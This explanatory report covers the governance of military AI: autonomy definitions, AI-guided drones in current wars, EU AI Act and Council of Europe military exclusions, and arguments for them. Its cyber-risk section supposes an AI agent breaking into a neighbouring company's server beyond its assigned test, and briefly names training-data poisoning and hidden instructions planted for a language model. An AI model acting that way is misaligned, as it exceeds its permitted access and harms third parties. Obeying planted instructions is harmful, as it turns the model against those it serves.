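# Governance of military AI and AI-related cyber risk, and why it differs from civilian AI regulation

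## What are military AI and AI-related cyber risk?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task. It includes software that forecasts how much fuel a brigade will need and drones that find and attack vehicles without a human operator. AI-related cyber risk is the danger that AI adds to cyber operations, which use computer networks to spy on, disrupt, damage or take over other systems. The two subjects overlap because an enemy can attack an army through software it depends on, and an AI model that writes code for a bank can also write it for a military hacking unit.

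Most civilian AI laws exclude military uses. Armed forces must instead follow the law of war, their own policies and their procurement contracts.

### Two measures for sorting military AI

"Killer robots" are a small part of military AI, though public debate about it tends to begin with them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also includes intelligence, logistics, command support, electronic warfare and targeting. It classifies these uses by whether the system takes a direct part in lethal force and by how much of the decision people hand over to it.

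| Use | Closeness to lethal force | What the system does without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Supply planning | Far away: an error leaves a unit short of parts | Sometimes the whole task, including placing orders |
| Intelligence summaries | A step or two away: a commander may act on the summary | Selects what goes in and what stays out; a person reads the result |
| Target recommendation | Close: an approved recommendation leads to a strike | Finds and ranks targets; a person formally decides |
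| Autonomous drone | Direct | Selects and attacks a target after launch |

The harm a military AI system can cause does not rise in step with its autonomy. A supply system may reorder spare parts all year without human review, and the worst result is surplus parts in the wrong place. Target recommendation software has no formal power to decide, but people die if it is wrong and an officer accepts its output. Such software, which gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations while a person formally decides, is called a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

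A system's place in the table also depends on the task it is used for. A large language model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many different tasks, and dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The same model can draft a supply report and summarise intercepted phone calls. If the summary wrongly places a militia unit in a school, and a planner copies that line into a target file, a model also used for office work has contributed to a strike.

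Ordinary people seem to make similar distinctions. In January 2026, Jungherr and his co-authors surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as automation increased. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated least appropriate in every country. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, whose publics have the most direct experience of these weapons.

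### In the loop, on the loop, and informed

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before the system takes it, and a human on the loop if the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. An air-defence gun that fires at incoming rockets by itself, with a soldier at the cut-off switch, has a human on the loop.

U.S. policy draws a related distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main policy on such weapons at the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select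 a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons exposes this gap.

Neither loop guarantees a good decision. An officer who has ten minutes to approve or reject forty recommended targets has fifteen seconds for each. That officer is in the loop and formally makes every decision, but probably learns little about any target. Informed human judgment requires a person with the information, time and authority to disagree with the machine. According to Jungherr and colleagues, that person must understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the outcome. The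 Pentagon's directive partly meets this standard. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements help operators get the information they need, but operators also need time to use it.

### Current use in war

Ukraine has the best-documented cases. Russian electronic warfare often cuts the radio link to a drone just before impact, so Ukrainian developers made software on the drone steer it through the last stretch of the attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains the technique, called target lock, in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator marks the target on the video feed. If jamming then cuts off satellite navigation, the video or the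 command link, the software keeps tracking the target and steers the drone into it. Mother Jones reports that many drones in this war fly the last 500 metres this way. By the Pentagon's definition such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, but the pilot cannot call off the attack once the link is lost.

The Ukrainian defence ministry wants more AI-guided drones. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (Censor.NET) describes a trial that the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. The ministry also claims that hits with AI guidance have increased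 tenfold since the start of 2026, and that units already use more than 70 models of AI-based systems to engage targets. These figures come from a party to the war, and the tenfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting number.

The ministry adds that a human makes the decision on use, but that can be true of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them. If the pilot picks out one vehicle before handing over control, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the pilot only sends the drone to an area to look for vehicles of a certain type, it is autonomous.

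Ukraine also uses AI against the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends at its cities. In *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, Varenikova describes watching a test of an interceptor made by SkyFall, which trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. SkyFall reports dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions in total. A Shahed is about the least troubling target an AI weapon could have because nobody is on board, but SkyFall is also quietly testing software that recognises people.

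Evidence that anyone has killed with a fully autonomous weapon is weaker. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in September 2026 that he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. Global Issues' *AI* (2026), which carried his remarks, described the deployment as alleged and noted that Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons too. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) records a Russian strike on Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance. It also reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so.

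In Gaza and Iran, AI is reportedly used mostly at an earlier stage, to propose targets. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. That period covers the war in Gaza and Israeli operations elsewhere, and the figure counts detections rather than strikes. Still, human analysts could not study that many targets with much care, so the figure matters for any claim about human review.

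Jungherr and colleagues cite press reports that AI-enabled target selection allowed the United States to hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time during its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Subsequent reports of civilian casualties increased concern about the use of software in targeting. According to Mother Jones, the Pentagon's tools in that war include Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic whose users include many civilians in offices.

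Sudan is the hardest case to classify because it is unclear how much of the drone warfare there involves AI. *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes*, published by allAfrica, reports that the UN Human Rights Office verified at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes. In the first half of the year, the office documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on healthcare facilities. Mother Jones attributes some of the deaths to semi-autonomous drones. According to The Jerusalem Post, a UN mission found evidence that foreign suppliers gave the Sudanese army loitering munitions, which hover over an area before striking. *Drones are Making Sudan's War Even Deadlier for Civilians* (Khaled, 2026) quotes a Sudanese rights group, the Emergency Lawyers, as saying that some drones carry visual technology capable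 of distinguishing targets, but that description would also fit a drone with a good camera and a human pilot. Sudan is therefore firm evidence of what cheap drones do to civilians but weak evidence about military AI, so reports that conflate the two should be read with care.

### Three kinds of cyber risk

People use "AI cyber risk" for three separate problems, with different culprits and different remedies.

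One AI-related cyber risk is that attackers can use AI as a tool. A model can search software for flaws, write code that exploits them, draft an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, or carry out several of these steps in a row. The target may not use AI itself, so a water company with old control software faces this risk as much as an air force does.

Another cyber risk is an attack on an AI system. An attacker can tamper with a model's training data so that the model later misidentifies a certain kind of vehicle, feed false signals to a drone's sensors, or hide an instruction in a document that a language model will read and may follow. The Pentagon's directive lists enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. An attacker who corrupts target recommendation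 software can misdirect a strike without access to any weapon, because an officer who trusts the recommendations will act on them.

The remaining problem is that an AI agent can break into a system without an attacker directing it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a security team tells an agent to test one server, and the agent breaks into a neighbouring company's server because the answer it needs is stored there. Nobody ordered the intrusion or hijacked the agent, so it is unclear how to divide responsibility between the developer who trained it and the team that gave it network access.

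These categories can be hard to separate in practice. A hidden instruction can make a defender's AI agent attack the network it guards, and for the first hours an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent was hijacked or went wrong on its own. Rules for weapons may not cover such tools either. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts autonomous cyberspace capabilities from its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, so the senior review required for many autonomous weapons does not extend to an autonomous hacking tool.

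### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever weapon a force uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three duties that matter most for AI. The United States and Israel never joined the treaty, but the core of these duties still binds them as customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation.

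Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A drone crew may hit a truck carrying shells to the front, but not the same model of truck carrying bread to a market. The two trucks can look identical to image-recognition software.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A lone sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but destroying the block with forty families inside to kill him would be excessive. The test is based on what the commander expected before the attack, so it depends heavily on what the commander knew. It also requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit.

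Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians: verify the target, choose the weapon and timing that will do the least harm, give warning when circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If bombing an arms factory at midnight would work as well as bombing it at noon, the commander should wait until the workers have gone home. The duty to take precautions continues after launch for as long as anyone can still stop the weapon, and that period is shorter when a drone finishes its attack without a link to its operator.

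### How civilian AI regulation usually works

Civilian regulators mostly treat AI as a product with an intended purpose. The fullest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts uses by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It lists others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and places light duties or none on most of the rest. General-purpose models have their own duties because their makers cannot know every use in advance.

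Once the high-risk duties take effect, a company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, will have to assess the risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Before the software goes on sale, it must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the company carries out this check itself, so the system relies heavily on later enforcement by national authorities, which can demand the documents, test the product and order it off the market. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches, and 35 million euros or 7 per cent for banned uses. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

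This approach depends on the seller being able to state the software's purpose before the sale and an inspector being allowed to examine it. Those conditions hold fairly well for recruiting software but poorly for target recommendation software, and the Act excludes military uses altogether.

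## How do civilian AI laws leave out military uses?

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on what people use a system for, so the same system can leave the Act's scope and later return to it. Lawmakers elsewhere have based exclusions on other criteria, such as the ministry or type of contract involved.

### The wording of the EU exclusion

The EU AI Act's military exclusion is in Article 2(3), which negotiators settled in the final stages of their talks, according to the legal forum Verfassungsblog. The article begins with a general rule that the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. For example, if a government hires a private company to run part of its counter-espionage, that work stays outside the Act.

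The next sentence excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells face-recognition software to both shops and an army must still comply with the Act for the product it sells to shops. The army's own use stays exempt because of the words "in so far".

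The exclusion covers sale, first deployment and use separately. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available in the EU, while "putting into service" includes supplying it for one's own use. An exclusion limited to sales would not have covered software that an army writes for itself. The exclusion also applies "with or without modification", so an army can use a commercial product as sold or rebuild it.

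The Act's exemption depends on how a system is used rather than what it was designed for. A system designed for soldiers comes under the Act when police use it, while one designed for shops is exempt when soldiers use it. The European Commission's FAQ page *Scope and objectives* is less precise than the law when it describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes.

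The type of entity does not matter either. The exemption covers a private contractor working for a military purpose, but it does not automatically cover everything an army does. The Act does not define "military" or "defence" purposes, so lawyers could dispute whether it exempts a defence ministry that uses software to screen applicants for civilian office jobs. The Commission would probably resist a broad reading, since its guidelines on banned uses emphasise a narrow interpretation of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

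Article 2(3) also deals with AI systems that are not sold or deployed in the EU but whose output is used there. According to an EU document on EU Monitor, the Act excludes such output if it is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An American company could therefore analyse satellite images in Virginia and send the results to a Baltic army without coming under the Act.

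Most of the detail on changes of purpose is in *Recital 24* of the preamble, available from the Future of Life Institute. The recital also gives the legislators' reasons for the exclusion, which the next section examines. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but, unlike its articles, are not binding, so the rules on changes of purpose have a weaker legal basis than the exclusion itself.

### One program, four users

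Suppose a company builds a program that compares faces in video with a stored list. An army buys it, then lends it to border police. The company later sells the program to a hospital, and the army then buys the hospital version.

| Stage | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must comply with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Built for an army | No | Nobody |
| Lent to border police | Yes, to the police's use | The border police |
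| Sold to a hospital | Yes | The company as provider; the hospital has a user's duties |
| Bought back by the army | Not to the army's use | Nobody for that use; the company still must for the civilian product |

At first, soldiers use the program to search drone footage for enemy commanders. The Act does not require the company to write technical documentation or complete a conformity assessment, even though it is a private, for-profit firm.

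Lending the system to the border police, even for a month, brings it under the Act, because Recital 24 covers temporary use for law enforcement or public security. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose is responsible for making it comply, unless it already does. The police would therefore have to show that a system they did not build meets the Act's standards. They might need to know whose faces the company trained it on, but the army may have classified that information, and the recital does not require the army to share it.

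The police would have until 2 December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk duties, since identifying people in border control is on its high-risk list. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses to that date. The Act's bans already apply, including strict limits on live face recognition by police in public spaces.

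A government could also argue that the police were protecting national security, for example by looking for members of a terrorist cell. If so, the exclusion would cover the loan. Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that the exclusion is in tension with existing case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A court might therefore check whether the police were really protecting national security, but they would have the program in the meantime.

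The hospital wants to find confused patients who have wandered off their ward. Here the company is the provider because it sells the program for a civilian purpose under its own name. Identifying people at a distance by their faces is also on the list, so the company must complete the assessment and documentation once the high-risk duties begin. The hospital must follow the instructions, keep logs and assign a trained person to oversee the program. If the company offers the same product to the hospital and the army, then under the recital the company is responsible for compliance, but the army is free to use its own copy.

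When the army buys the hospital version, the army's use of it again falls outside the Act. The army may load a new list of faces and switch off the logging and oversight functions that the company built for the hospital, and the Act does not require it to tell a regulator.

### Dual-use systems

Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, says in an interview in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. This is true of the Act's articles, but Recital 24 specifies who must comply when a system has both civilian and military purposes. A more serious problem is that no one may be able to check a military system properly by the time it reaches civilians.

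Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that they cannot. By then, he told Besliu, regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data, trained the model or chose their assumptions. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX similarly says that a military developer may have trained the system on classified material, or on images of people who never consented, so the finished system may fail civilian standards. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that military AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory".

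Gambula is right that such systems are not developed without rules, but military standards are designed for military needs. Testing whether a camera recognises a tank in fog does not show whether the program confuses elderly patients in a hospital. The critics' argument is stronger here, especially since no single EU institution tracks what happens to AI from the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research, after a project ends.

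It is less clear how often military AI moves into civilian use. Besliu names two companies in Fund projects that develop dual-use AI. Indra of Spain aims its IndraMind product at defence operations and civilian infrastructure. Hensoldt says nobody has deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. These examples show that a transfer is possible, but they are not evidence that an unsafe one has happened.

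Besliu's clearest example of actual use is Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, which used the consumer product Google Photos and face recognition from the company Corsight to help identify potential targets. The AI Act does not govern the Israeli army, but if an EU army did the same, Recital 24 would exempt its use of the photo software, just as it exempts the army that buys the hospital's program.

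### General-purpose models

The exclusion applies less clearly to large language models. The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained component, from a system, which is a working product built around it, such as a chatbot with an interface. The opening paragraph of INNOQ's *Article 2 Scope* applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems.

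A company that sells the same model to banks, schools and an army must still write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also evaluate it and reduce serious risks, including those from its hacking ability. Having a military customer does not remove these duties. However, if the army builds an intelligence tool on the model, that tool is exempt because it has a military purpose.

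Three matters remain unclear:

- **A model sold only to an army.** Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exclude it, because it is a model and not a system. Legislators can hardly have wanted a defence contractor to document a secret model for civilian officials in Brussels, but the article does not make an exception for one. The reservation for national security might help the contractor, though not every defence task is obviously a matter of national security.
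- **Serious incidents.** Companies with the most capable models must report serious incidents to the authorities. If an army's intelligence tool misreads a message and a strike kills civilians, the army's use is exempt, but the company's reporting duty belongs to the model. The company may never learn of the error if the army runs the model on a closed network.
- **Retraining.** An army or its contractor may retrain a commercial model on military data until it behaves quite differently. The original company's documents would then describe a model that the army no longer uses, and Article 2(3) contains no rule for deciding when the altered version counts as a separate model.

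A court or the Commission could close these gaps in the text. For now, the Act imposes civilian duties on the company that makes the model and no duties on the people who use it in a war.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the AI Act, it has separate rules for national security and for national defence.

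Under Article 3(2), states may choose whether to apply the Convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and must respect democratic institutions. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The Convention still covers ordinary police work, as well as dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security.

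Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention in a single, unconditional sentence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's remit. The explanatory report notes that international law still covers AI in defence.

The difference could matter when an army watches civilians. A government whose intelligence agency scans the faces of protesters can use the national security exemption but must accept its condition. If soldiers run the same cameras around a base, the government may call it national defence, which would leave it with no obligations under the Convention. The treaty doesn't define "national security" or "national defence", so governments have a reason to prefer the defence label.

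Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". That term fits the defence clause better, since the national security exemption is conditional. Still, the condition adds little, because it largely repeats states' existing obligations under human rights treaties.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights is not in force. It can take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a wait of at least three months. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May, so the treaty could not take effect before February 2027. The signatories include the United States, Israel and Ukraine, but the Convention would not cover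 their military targeting software even if all three ratified it.

### Laws outside Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the EU model. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. If AI must be both developed and used for those purposes to qualify, the exemption is narrower than the EU's, because it would not cover an army's use of a face-recognition program developed for a hospital.

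Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024 and later postponed, exempts work under a contract with the U.S. Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce or NASA, unless the work involves a high-risk system that helps decide who gets a job or a home. A company that sold recruiting software to the Pentagon would therefore still have been covered. The EU Act leaves the same question open for the payroll clerk.

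A Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. A test based on who controls a system is easier to apply than one based on its purpose, but this one would have exempted the defence ministry's hiring software as well as its weapons.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 national jurisdictions and the EU, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It omits the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The paper reports that military exclusions similar to the EU's recur across the sample, and for that reason it leaves defence and national security out of its count. Governments often do not publish their rules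 in these areas, so a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether one exists. The survey is evidence that military exclusions are common, but it does not show how many countries have one or how the wording varies.

Only 22 per cent of the civilian provisions that Schwab and colleagues identified were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Repealing the military exclusions in those jurisdictions would therefore not, on its own, require a company to evaluate a language model it sells to an army.

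## Why are military uses left out, and do the reasons hold?

Defenders of the military exclusions argue that the legislator lacks power over defence, that the law of war is better suited to military AI, that product safety law cannot govern a product meant to cause harm, that outside audits would expose secrets, and that a state that restrains itself alone loses to its rivals. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on the first two arguments.

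Only the argument about legal powers supports a complete exclusion, and it does so only for military operations. The other arguments are reasons to write separate rules for military AI.

### Power over defence

The argument about legal powers has three steps:

1. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to.
2. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State".
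3. Whatever an army does with AI is a matter of national security.

The claim about armies is too broad. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021) held that Article 4(2) does not put the organisation of armed forces wholly outside EU law, although EU law must not hinder their essential tasks. The case concerned a Slovenian non-commissioned officer's overtime for continuous guard duty at his barracks, where the defence ministry counted only eight hours of each day as work. The Court held that EU working-time rules do not apply to operations or to initial and operational training, but can apply to administration, maintenance, repair and health services, unless these are part of an operation or the immediate preparations for one.

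If the same division held for AI, EU law could cover software that reads scans in a domestic military hospital but not software that recommends targets. The judgment was about working hours and does not change the wording of the AI Act, but it suggests that the treaty did not force legislators to exempt the hospital software.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The case was one of several about laws that made telecommunications companies keep customers' data or pass it to intelligence agencies. According to the Court's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), EU privacy law applied because the governments had placed duties on private companies.

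*La Quadrature du Net* also distinguishes national security from public security. National security means protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. According to extracts in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (2020), such threats differ in nature and seriousness from the general risk of disturbances, even serious ones, to public security.

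A government's powers depend on whether it is protecting national security or public security. If it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, it can order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. To protect public security or fight serious crime, it can order them to keep this data only for selected people or places. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) points out that in the later *SpaceNet* case, the Court required "sufficiently concrete circumstances" before a government can claim a national security threat.

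Although a court can apply this test to a government's order, a software company can hardly do so before a sale. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog that when a product goes on the market, nobody can tell whether its users will face a foreseeable threat or a general one.

The Court may soon extend this approach to other security measures. In a case about Huawei equipment in Estonia, Advocate General Ćapeta accepted that states may exclude a risky manufacturer from their mobile networks if the measure is proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24*, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Court To Clarify EU Boundaries On National Security Measures* (2026), she would require a specific assessment of the equipment and its risks, not just general suspicion about the manufacturer's origin. Her opinion does not bind the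 Court.

National courts can enforce such limits, but doing so may take years. A court in Tallinn awarded two men 150,000 euros each because Estonia had made telecommunications companies collect everyone's data, according to ERR News' *Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data*. The court found that Estonian law had conflicted with EU law since a Court of Justice ruling in December 2016. It also found that after Estonia's Supreme Court confirmed the conflict in 2021, the government and parliament took no steps to resolve it for more than three years.

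Defenders of the exclusion can reply that none of these cases involved a weapon, and that the Slovenian judgment left military operations outside EU working time law. Critics answer that the AI Act regulates a market. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, responding to drafts of the Act in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, argues that the Act sets minimum rules for selling and using AI and leaves national security policy to member states. Vogiatzoglou goes further, arguing that the exclusion conflicts with the Court's case law because it covers private companies as well as governments. This argument is doubtful, because the Court was deciding how far an existing law applied, and legislators need not use all the power they have. The critics need only the weaker claim that the EU could have regulated private suppliers and chose not to.

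The argument also doesn't explain the exclusions in most other places. The parliaments of South Korea and Canada can make laws for their own armies. Colorado is closer to the EU's position, since an American state has little power over the federal armed forces.

### The law of war as the better fit

Fighting differs from anything civilian law normally covers. A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier, and a commander may lawfully order an attack that will probably kill some civilians. International humanitarian law has tests for these decisions, and a second set of rules for the same acts could confuse the people who have to obey them. ECNL quotes a 2021 draft of the AI Act that called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. The recital in the final Act keeps that reasoning.

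The problem is with the "other military activities", such as recruiting, training, guarding bases and delivering aid, because most of international humanitarian law applies only during armed conflict. ECNL asks what would happen if soldiers on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission used face recognition that also claimed to read people's emotions. If the mission is not a party to an armed conflict, international humanitarian law may not cover this use. Even in wartime, that law mostly concerns how people fight, and it does not require a software company to document its training data.

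A defender of the military exemption could reply that product rules might interfere with a lawful attack. Suppose a civilian law required every drone to keep its logs, but an army wanted a captured drone to erase them before the enemy could read them. Erasing them would break the civilian law even if the attack was lawful. This is a good reason to let the law of war prevail where it conflicts with product rules, but no such conflict arises over an army's payroll software.

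Cheverton (2025) makes a similar distinction from a defence perspective in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She writes that the law of armed conflict governs AI in operations. Outside operations, she expects that courts' interpretations of civilian law could affect criminal, contractual and other liability.

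The argument therefore supports separate rules for combat and operations close to it. It also depends on those rules being good enough, which the next two sections examine.

### Safety rules for weapons

Product safety law requires a seller to limit the harm a product does when people use it as intended, but weapons are intended to cause harm. A missile that could not hurt anyone would meet this requirement but be useless, so on this argument, product safety law cannot govern weapons.

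This argument treats intended and unintended harm as the same thing. Soldiers want a grenade to explode near the enemy and not in their own hands, and weapons engineers work hard to make that happen. EU law already requires a conformity assessment for explosives used in quarries, although that law also leaves out explosives for armed forces. ECNL describes the AI Act's requirements as very basic ones that mostly ensure a system is accurate, robust and secure and works to its specification. An army needs all of that, because if recognition software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the army may kill patients and waste a missile.

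Defenders of the exclusion have a better argument when they point to civilian duties that are harder to apply to military uses. A company that sells recruiting software must reduce the risks to applicants until the remaining risk is acceptable. In an attack, the acceptable risk to civilians depends on the military advantage the commander expects, which an inspector cannot know when the software goes on sale. Enemies also adapt, so software that recognises 98 per cent of tanks in a test may do much worse once they cover their tanks with branches and netting.

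Weapons therefore need different tests, including some for resistance to deliberate deception, and someone has to check each attack as well as the weapon itself. These differences don't justify exempting military software that orders spare parts.

### Audits and secrets

Civilian regulators can demand documents and test results. For targeting software, these would show when it fails, perhaps including the kind of camouflage that makes it mistake a tank for a lorry. An enemy who obtained them could camouflage its tanks that way. Each additional reader also gives the enemy another person to bribe and another computer to hack, so people who make this argument conclude that outsiders should not see the documents at all.

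Public registers carry a similar risk. Cheverton warns that a register could expose military tools even if it did not list them, because it might include the commercial or open-source models the tools are built on.

Outside review can be confidential, however. Under the AI Act, when a police force develops its own high-risk system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them. Legislators could give military auditors the same kind of access.

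Courts also handle secret evidence. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes cases in which Hungary treated foreign residents as national security risks without telling them why. The Court of Justice held in *GM* (2022) that an asylum authority must tell the person at least the essence of the grounds, even if a judge can see the full file. In several later cases, the security agencies withdrew their finding of a risk rather than disclose the grounds. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which campaigned against the system, and the agencies may have been protecting a valuable source. Still, the withdrawals give some reason to question how strong the original assessments were.

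In September 2026, an advocate general took a similar view in a case about companies that Lithuania had excluded from public contracts on security grounds. Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions* reports that the non-binding opinion calls for courts to examine the classified material independently. Maculevičienė, in *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law*, warns of an "accountability gap" if the security agency and the contracting authority each leave a company's objections to the other. Military AI could have the same problem if the army trusted the contractor's tests and the contractor assumed that the army would do its own.

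The comparison with courts has limits. A judge usually reads one file about one person or company, while an auditor would need technical skill, and would need repeated access because the software keeps changing. A leaked list of a weapon's weaknesses could also do more damage than a leaked immigration file. These are reasons to keep the audit team small and its reports secret, but not to exclude all auditors from outside the chain of command. The secrecy argument is much stronger against foreign inspectors, because a security clearance cannot make a rival state's inspector trustworthy.

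### Restraint between rivals

AI may give an army an advantage, and rules may delay or limit that advantage. If a rival ignores the rules, a state that follows them could end up weaker.

A simple game shows when this is true. Two rival states each choose either to restrain themselves, for example by not deploying fully autonomous weapons, or to race. The payoffs in the table are invented. Higher numbers are better, and state A's payoff comes first.

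| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it because each state gains by breaking its promise.

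Inspections can change the result. Suppose both states promise restraint and inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats gets 1 if inspectors catch it and 5 if they do not, so its average payoff is 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Restraint gives it 3 as long as the other state complies. Restraint is therefore the better choice if *p* is greater than one half, which means inspectors can miss almost half of violations and still deter cheating.

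But inspections also reveal information to a rival. Call the resulting loss *k*, and assume that both states bear it whether or not they cheat. The treaty is then worth 3 − *k* to each state and an open race is worth 1, so neither gains by signing if *k* is 2 or more. A workable treaty needs inspections thorough enough to catch more than half of all cheating but limited enough to keep *k* below 2.

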